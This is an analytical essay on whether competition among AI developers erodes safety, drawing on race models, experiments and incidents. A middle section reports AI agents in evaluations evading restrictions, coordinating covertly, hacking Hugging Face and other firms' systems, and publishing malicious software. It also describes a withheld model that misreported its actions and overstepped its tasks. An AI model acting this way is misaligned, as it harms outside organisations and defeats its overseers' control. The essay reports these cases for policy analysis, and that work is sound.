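A player expects the same loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so the size of that loss does not affect which it prefers. It prefers to lead if (1 − 2S)πV is more than the investment I. In an example where the system is as likely to be aligned as not, the investment is 10 and the follower gets nothing, a player will deploy if AGI is worth more than 20. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, deploying has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 120. Raising the loss to 1,000 raises the second threshold to 1,020 but leaves the first at 20. The paper calls the range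 between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

The danger gives each player a reason to hurry if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a player that considers its system ten percentage points safer expects to gain an extra 10 from being first. In the example, this covers the whole investment, so the player would deploy even an AGI worth almost nothing. Both players can reason this way, although at most one of them can be right about having the safer system. Several heads of AI companies have made this kind of argument for entering the race or staying in it.

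The two losses cancel only if, when one player waits, its rival deploys an equally safe system at the same moment. If waiting gave both sides another year for safety research, the player that waited would face a lower chance of catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect its decision. This assumption about waiting is the main difference from the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose their pace before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the shared danger is large enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously as safety improves, and they sometimes pause.

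### Three assumptions about real developers

All these models assume that making AI safer slows a company down or weakens its product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mention spending on testing, careful data selection and research into social effects. They add that a company may have to sell a weaker product, such as a self-driving car with a lower top speed, or decide not to build some products. Chips running safety experiments also can't train the next model at the same time. Safety work may still contribute something to progress, since the argument requires only that the company could have gone faster by spending the money on something else.

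Developers often do work that makes an AI both safer and more competitive. A chatbot that stops inventing legal advice, for example, is safer and easier to sell. Safety research can also benefit from stronger models, as some opponents of racing concede. Armstrong's model, which trades safety for capability one for one, therefore overstates the tradeoff for part of what companies call safety. Suppose that in the race among five ignorant teams, no customer would buy an AI with a safety level below 0.7. The teams would stop cutting safety at that level, and the chance of disaster would be 30 percent instead of 60 percent. They would still drop every precaution that customers don't notice, likely including precautions against rare catastrophes.

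The next assumption is that the winner takes most of the reward. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be false. A company that enters a market late can copy the pioneer's research, see what customers want and know which rules will apply, and some management scholars argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases. In Armstrong's model, a good second place corresponds to low enmity (e), and five ignorant teams with μ = 2 take complete precautions when e is 0.4 or less.

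Evidence that followers catch up within months thus also counts against the worst versions of these models. But companies may still compete to stay ahead without any finish line, and Askell and colleagues note that this also rewards speed, especially when the gap is small. The pressure to cut safety also depends more on what firms believe the prize is worth than on its actual value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in being first, and such firms would cut safety even if the prize turned out to be ordinary.

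Finally, the models assume that developers know how dangerous their technology is. In them, a team that gives up a tenth of its safety knows it has added exactly ten percentage points to the chance of disaster. Real engineers have badly misjudged such dangers. Polborn recalls an early hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had calculated, because they had assumed one form of lithium was nearly inert. Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks are hard to interpret, so a company may honestly underestimate the risk of its own system.

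Misjudging the risk could make developers too cautious or too bold, but in a race the bold errors do more damage. If five companies estimate the danger differently, the most optimistic one will take the fewest precautions and so have the best chance of finishing first. Better information about risk would help, but only up to a point, since the teams in Armstrong's model know the risk exactly and take it anyway. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise attributes unsafe choices to competition itself and not only to misjudged risk.

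### What customers and courts reward

None of the race models above includes a reason for customers to prefer the safer product. In most industries, that preference and the fear of lawsuits and regulators give companies good reason to be careful. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though being first to market is valuable. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make selling a dangerous drug very expensive. Drug companies still compete, but without letting safety fall below a level the public accepts.

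Competition can also increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several firms that build it into their products, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. If the chatbot misleads people about cancellation terms, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. An agency that invests in a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others. Because all the agencies want this advantage, they generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

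The result is less reassuring about frontier developers, which are the suppliers in Tsoy's model. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it is not fully paid for the benefits to the firms and their customers. A legal minimum raises investment by both the supplier and the firms, but a strict one lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

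That limit reflects how markets enforce safety. Customers can punish a fault if they can detect it and it hurts them. A business will soon notice if its AI agent pays some invoices twice. But it cannot tell whether the underlying model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, and it may not pay more for one that wouldn't. Customers can reasonably wait to see which invoice agents fail before choosing one, but waiting is a terrible approach when a failure cannot be undone.

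Many people harmed by AI systems are not customers. Askell and colleagues compare them with pedestrians, who are endangered by the faulty brakes of cars they never bought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people who appear in fake intimate images that others made with AI. Liability can cover these harms if a court can identify who caused them and put a value on them. It works badly for diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, because no single company caused them.

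Liability also can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $11 billion on removing the danger, even though doing so would prevent $100 billion of expected damage. If a rival is about to overtake it, the developer has reason to spend even less, because putting money and time into prevention might also lose it the market.

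No developer would have to pay for a disaster that destroyed the courts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability could still deter developers, because a developer with a misaligned system cannot know beforehand whether it will end civilization or cause a smaller disaster, after which courts would still exist and the company would have to pay.

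## Whether people and firms take less care when they compete

In the theoretical models, rivals give up safety for speed because of payoffs that researchers chose. To find out whether real competitors do the same, experimenters have put people, and later language models, into a simplified AI race. Economists have studied the same question in older industries where some firms face more competition than others.

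### An AI race as a game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. Each player ran a company and in every round chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

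Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players got 1 point each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If one played Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

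The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race under some simple ways of playing. The last row gives the share of Unsafe moves that participants made after the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always Safe | 59 points | 59 points | 59 points |
| Both players always Unsafe | 61 points | 27 points | 7 points |
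| Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe | 109 points | 49 points | 12 points |
| One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | 109 points | 103 points | 99 points |
| Unsafe moves by participants | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but these attitudes did not. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and it played Unsafe somewhat more often.

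The table suggests that the maximum risk mattered so little partly because getting slightly ahead was tempting in every group. A player who makes a single Unsafe move against a rival who makes none wins the whole prize, and even in the 90 percent group that move carries a risk of only 10 percent. That temptation doesn't explain why people went on to play Unsafe more than half the time, which cost them a lot of money at the higher risks.

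In further analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had just done so. But in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, a result that was barely significant. When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more Unsafe play.

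These results are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose the comparisons after seeing the data. Trying enough comparisons will turn up some patterns by chance, so the results are a good reason to run another experiment but weak evidence by themselves. A player's position in the race also depends partly on their earlier choices, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A cleaner test would give some players a random head start or have them play against a computer with preset moves.

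The game could not show whether competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require some people to make the same choices alone. The game also put only the players' own earnings at risk. People might take more care if a setback hurt strangers, or less care because they would not lose their own money.

A month later, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

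People differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people. Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and in each, both players began with Safe. A model could also behave differently from people while having a similar average. GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average, but the rival's last move, which best predicted what people did next, was little help in predicting what the model did.

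Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was high. Two players who trusted each other would do the same, according to the figures in the table, because mutual Unsafe play has a slightly higher payoff than mutual safety at 10 percent and a far lower one at 90. Trust may be easier for a model playing against its own copy than for two strangers, so the result is weak evidence of how it would treat a different company's model.

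The share of Unsafe moves also rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. If companies leave such decisions to AI agents, the agents' caution may depend heavily on what the companies tell them. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively. These results do not settle the theorists' dispute about the number of rivals, especially because the payoffs changed with the number of players.

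It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test and might do much better on it.

### Industries where competition varies

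Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive suits a study of racing because it records when each team collected its data and how well the finished structure fits them. This lets researchers measure the quality of the work separately from its importance. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, analyzed about 20,000 structures. They used facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They then compared promising projects, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

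Promising projects were about 60 percent more likely to involve two teams racing to solve the same protein structure. Scientists finished these projects more than two months sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter. Taking the proteins' size and complexity into account reduced this gap by only a tenth, so it doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve.

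Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded structural genomics consortia, which care less about winning. The consortia try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for ordinary laboratories. The two groups did equally good work on unpromising proteins, but on promising ones the quality of the ordinary laboratories' work fell by 0.4 standard deviations more than that of the consortia. Hill and Stein regard this as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition, since the consortia may compete a little too.

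In an experiment, researchers asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that the chance of another team working on it was either below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Those who expected a rival planned to finish sooner and run fewer checks before submitting. The projects were imaginary, but the answers agree with the record of real ones.

Teams that lose a race for scientific priority still receive much of the credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that losing teams received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. Substantial credit for losers should reduce the pressure to rush, as theoretical models predict, but it did not eliminate that pressure here. Teams may also overestimate how much they would lose by coming second.

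Private garages in New York State carry out the emissions tests that cars must pass. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot undercut each other, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A regular customer can bring in thousands of dollars of repairs.

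About 93 percent of cars passed inspection. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by around 0.07 percentage points, equivalent to passing about one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect persisted when Bennett and colleagues compared cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same area. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the fifth. New stations, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, reacted to rivals much more strongly than established ones.

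Three further comparisons suggest that stations were bending the rules to keep customers. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of the police or a utility, did not pass more cars when other stations were close. Competition also made no measurable difference for luxury cars, whose owners seldom shop around. It had almost no effect on cars from 2001 or later, on which cheating was harder. Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets some of its sensors, and the rules allowed only one reset sensor in newer cars, compared with two in older ones.

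One in 100 is a small effect compared with estimates from studies of an older tailpipe test, in New York and elsewhere, that stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. The tests differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the cheating would continue without a nearby competitor, because customers would still want their cars to pass. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that carmakers also tended to cheat more on emissions where competition was fiercer.

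The evidence from airlines is mixed. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. Competition tends to lower profits, so it might also make airlines less safe. But profits also fall in recessions or under bad management, and safety kept improving after Congress freed airlines to compete on fares and routes in 1978.

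A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a different relationship. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, the airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline's performance differed from its target, in either direction, an accident was 7 percent less likely. One explanation is that managers who are close to a target save small amounts wherever they can, including on safety, without deciding to take more risk. If so, pressure to meet a target that is just within reach may be more dangerous than being far behind. This danger would apply more to a company hurrying to match a rival's release date than to one that had given up the lead.

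### What made care fall or hold

Competition gives buyers more of what they reward, so it helps safety only if they reward safety. It doesn't always protect quality that buyers can see, although people often say it does. Anybody can look up how good a structure in the protein archive is, but scientists still hurried because credit went mainly to whoever finished first. New York's drivers could see what a lenient station offered, and they wanted it.

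Businesses will leave an AI supplier whose agents make costly mistakes, but some customers would rather have a model that refuses fewer requests. Those customers may move to the developer with the loosest safeguards, much as drivers moved to garages with lenient vehicle inspections. Publishing safety test results would therefore change little unless customers, investors or regulators acted on them.

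How much care a firm takes also depends on who its failures harm. A false pass benefits both the driver and the garage, while other people breathe the exhaust. An airline that neglects maintenance endangers its own passengers, crew and aircraft, so it has a reason to be careful that the garage lacks. Financial markets may add less incentive than one would expect. Scheraga and Ornstein found in *Market forces and airline safety* that airline shares move sharply after accidents, but concluded that this gives companies no direct motive to be safer. AI resembles both industries because some of its failures hurt the customer and others hurt strangers.

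Some careless work can be fixed later. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered most of the quality lost on promising proteins, usually by repeating the whole experiment. They estimate the cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, which is wasteful but tolerable. An AI company can likewise repair a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded or undo an attack that has already happened.

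Outside inspection can keep competing firms careful, but its quality matters. American airlines still answered to federal safety inspectors after 1978, which probably helps to explain why more competition did not bring more crashes. New York's motor vehicle department also checked its testing stations. In 2010 it made nearly 7,000 checks, at least one per station, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Stations with more rivals were still more lenient with older cars, but not with newer ones, because the newer cars' test was harder to fake.

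A test of an AI model is hard to fake only if the model behaves the same way during the test as in use. Volkswagen's cars contained devices that detected laboratory tests, and a model that could recognize a test could likewise behave differently during it. It also matters who chooses the inspector. A driver who expects to fail an inspection at one garage can go to another. A developer that selects and pays its own evaluators can also look for a more lenient one, unless the law assigns evaluators or someone else pays them.

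## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

Safety tests delay a launch, so a company in a hurry has a reason to shorten them, and journalists have twice reported that OpenAI did. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had fitted its safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into a single week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to examine GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but that some had less than a week for o3. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

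In 2025, OpenAI and its critics agreed that testing took less time but disagreed about whether it had become worse. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company was relying more on automated evaluations to speed up product development, though it still used human testers. Automated evaluations can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a week of testing may have covered more in 2025 than in 2023. But they check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

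The timing is consistent with the theory that competition makes developers rush. OpenAI tested GPT-4 at length when no competitor had a comparable model, and by the time of o3, several did. But by then OpenAI also had far more users, more investors to satisfy and more experience of testing, any of which could have affected how long it tested. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But even a company with no rivals might neglect safety in favor of products, because products bring in money.

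### Agents that escaped from their tests

The most serious known failures came in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was running about 700 AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that should have kept them off the internet. *AI agents are going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, describes how the agents turned an internal software registry into a message board, helped one another get around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Scientific American, they were looking for hidden answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected their systems.

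OpenAI had received warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were using a flaw to reach the open internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents communicating through an improvised message board, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

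OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. The company explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The broader monitoring it has since introduced uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. This is a real example of the trade-off described in theoretical models of AI races. The computing power required gave OpenAI a motive to monitor too little, but that doesn't show that OpenAI did so for this reason.

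Anthropic then searched 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered real companies' systems. Lupa.cz's *I Anthropicu omylem "utekly" AI modely na internet a hackly několik firem* traces them to Irregular, an outside testing firm that had left some machines connected to the internet. In one case, the company name invented for the test belonged to a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 found that company online, got into its database and continued even after recognizing that it was probably on the open internet. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and was downloaded by 15 systems. An internal model stopped its attack when it realized that it had left the test.

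In a similar incident, one of Meta's models used a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta too blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular. Google has also acknowledged unauthorized access by a model and attributed it to a badly configured test.

None of this shows that haste was the cause. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on very hard or even impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat. Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, considers OpenAI's sloppiness the real issue and notes that ExploitGym is designed to make systems get around security. An outside expert told Scientific American that it was "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get as far as it did. People can be sloppy or reckless without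 a competitor, and a mistake by a contractor that served two rivals is weak evidence of pressure inside either company.

The decision of June 27 comes closest to putting speed ahead of safety, since stopping the evaluation would have caused a delay and continuing it carried a risk. But staff at a company with no competitors might have made the same choice at the end of a long shift. Several companies may also have had such trouble within months without neglecting safety, because their models had become much better at hacking and test environments that contained the previous generation no longer contained this one. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

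Anthropic admitted to hurrying the disclosure of its incidents. It used AI agents to search the records because it wanted to publish quickly, and the agents missed a fourth case, from January, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had also had internet access.

### Telling a race from other causes

Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If rivals cause haste, a company should test for less time when a competitor is about to release a model than when none is. Researchers could check this if they had the start and end dates of each company's testing for a few dozen models, along with its rivals' launch dates. If commercial growth is the cause, testing should get shorter before conferences, funding rounds and the end of a financial quarter, even for products with no close competitor. If poor judgement is the cause, mistakes should also appear in unhurried work. If OpenAI is right that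 automation saves time without loss of quality, the number of serious faults discovered only after release should not have risen as testing times fell.

Internal messages would be more direct evidence. If an engineer asks for another week and is told that Google launches on Tuesday, that exchange is good evidence of racing. Courts and regulators can demand such messages, whereas a company describing its own accident is likely to focus on the technical failure.

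OpenAI has declared a "code red" in response to its rivals and moved resources to ChatGPT, which, according to Built In, puts other companies under pressure to match its pace. The episode shows that competitors can change OpenAI's priorities quickly, but it would show that safety suffers only if the engineers or chips came from safety work. Moving people from an advertising project to ChatGPT would not make anyone less safe, so it would help to know where the resources came from.

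### Releases that companies held back

Companies have also given up speed or sales for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software, and later added about 150 more. Ordinary customers waited about two months for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which launched for general use on June 9 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

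Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up by delaying Mythos Preview, but its lead was large enough to allow the delay. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, and the delay lasted two months. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer with a large lead can take more precautions. The delay does not seem to have deterred investors, since Anthropic raised $65 billion at around the same time, at a valuation of $965 billion. The case is good evidence that a clear leader can hold back a model, but weaker evidence that a company with a rival a few weeks behind could do the same.

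OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder test, because the company had planned to launch the model in October and its competitors were close. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The model did not always report its actions accurately and tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

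Still, these faults would also have annoyed customers, so the decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a rare, catastrophic danger that no user would see.

The harm to OpenAI was probably modest. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost some weeks. Moonshot and Anthropic released new models in October and November, but such models take months to prepare, so neither company can have built its model in response to an announcement on September 28. It is unknown whether they won customers who would otherwise have chosen OpenAI.

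OpenAI's interruptions of its own training are better evidence of restraint, since customers don't see them. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. On September 20 a research model found a flaw in the network settings and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Together the two stoppages lasted 25 days, about 27 percent of the best open model's 93-day lag in December, though OpenAI lost less time than that because other work continued.

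These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks during intense competition. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had attacked another company, when it faced angry victims and close public attention. It did not stop in May and June, when it had only internal warnings.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, reduced its model's hacking ability even though followers in a race are expected to exploit a leader's caution. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. K3.1 Pro still became the best open-weight model by early December. The safeguard was limited because anyone can download the weights and train the model further, perhaps on the material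 Moonshot left out.

### How Anthropic's safety policy spread

A cautious company might do more good by changing what its rivals do than by its own restraint. Anthropic had this in mind in September 2023, when it published the first safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The central promise of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was that the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), an announcement that reviews how this idea worked out, Anthropic says it hoped to start a "race to the top".

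Other developers soon published frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, gave credit to organizations that had published Responsible Scaling Policies. Google DeepMind's framework came out in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks and that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own limits. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since made such documents a legal requirement for large developers.

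OpenAI's acknowledgement makes it likely that Anthropic's example had some effect. But governments were pushing in the same direction. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, so some frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic.

The safety measures that spread furthest were the easiest to adopt, such as writing down capability thresholds. Some companies also copied the automatic filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons. These filters use computing power and irritate users with false alarms, so they are a better example of a first mover raising standards. Protecting a model's weights from theft by a foreign government is much harder. Anthropic no longer promises to do that alone, and it cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of protection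 as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also admits that its thresholds failed to persuade others of the danger. It had expected a model that crossed one to be a clear signal for companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous either. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end.

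### Permission to relax if a rival does

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Under *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a system. It must also judge that relaxing its requirements would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

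These conditions would be easiest to meet when the danger was greatest. If a rival's model already gave any would-be terrorist most of the help an AI can offer, a second model with weak safeguards would add little to the overall risk, so OpenAI could relax its own safeguards. If the rival had no safeguards, OpenAI would need only a few to stay more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

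The clause makes sense for dangers that fit Polborn's model, in which only the most reckless developer's restrictions matter. A freely available AI model that explains how to make a pathogen is roughly such a danger. Polborn's model doesn't cover an agent that breaks out of its developer's own computers, as OpenAI's did, because a rival's carelessness would not have made the attack on Hugging Face any less harmful.

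At the same time, OpenAI also loosened its framework by no longer requiring tests for political persuasion. It said the danger did not meet its definition of severe harm and called for solutions at the level of society. Neither reason concerns rivals. A critic on LessWrong, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version better organized but thought it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

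Anthropic had an escape clause before OpenAI did. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception in a footnote, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added its clause six months later. The similarity does not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but developers can copy a first mover's exceptions as well as its rules.

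### What happened to the promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause training if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, from February 2026. It told Business Insider that the reasons included "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

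Anthropic's decision to give up a safety promise is the most direct evidence that competition has loosened a developer's safety rules, because the company itself gives that reason. Its explanation calls for some caution, since blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting that a promise had become a burden. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise because of what rivals might do later.

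The text also describes the old policy as one that applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The October 2024 footnote contradicts this, because it shows that the old promise was already conditional, though few readers noticed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if rivals are careful or far behind.

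An appendix sets out when Anthropic must delay. The main commitments apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it commits to for a highly capable model |
|---|---|
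| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival is close, and its precautions are poor or unknown | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause |

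The last row follows from the gap between the other two. It describes a close race, where the models predict the most danger. This may also be the usual case, since frontier developers keep overtaking one another and hide their newest systems. The second row is hard to meet because it requires evidence about every relevant rival. If there were four rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only 66 percent.

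The appendix follows the strategy a player should use in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice only if the others cooperate too. It could help if several companies adopted similar terms and let outsiders check their precautions. If nobody can check, each company can justify continuing by saying it doesn't know what the others are doing.

The appendix also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a rival's precaution that it lacks, if the precaution would clearly reduce risk and be no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival. Anthropic need not delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome this commitment as support for a race to the top and urge other companies to make the same one.

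Before the revision, one threshold was a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, when the obligation was about to apply, Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not simply avoid the work.

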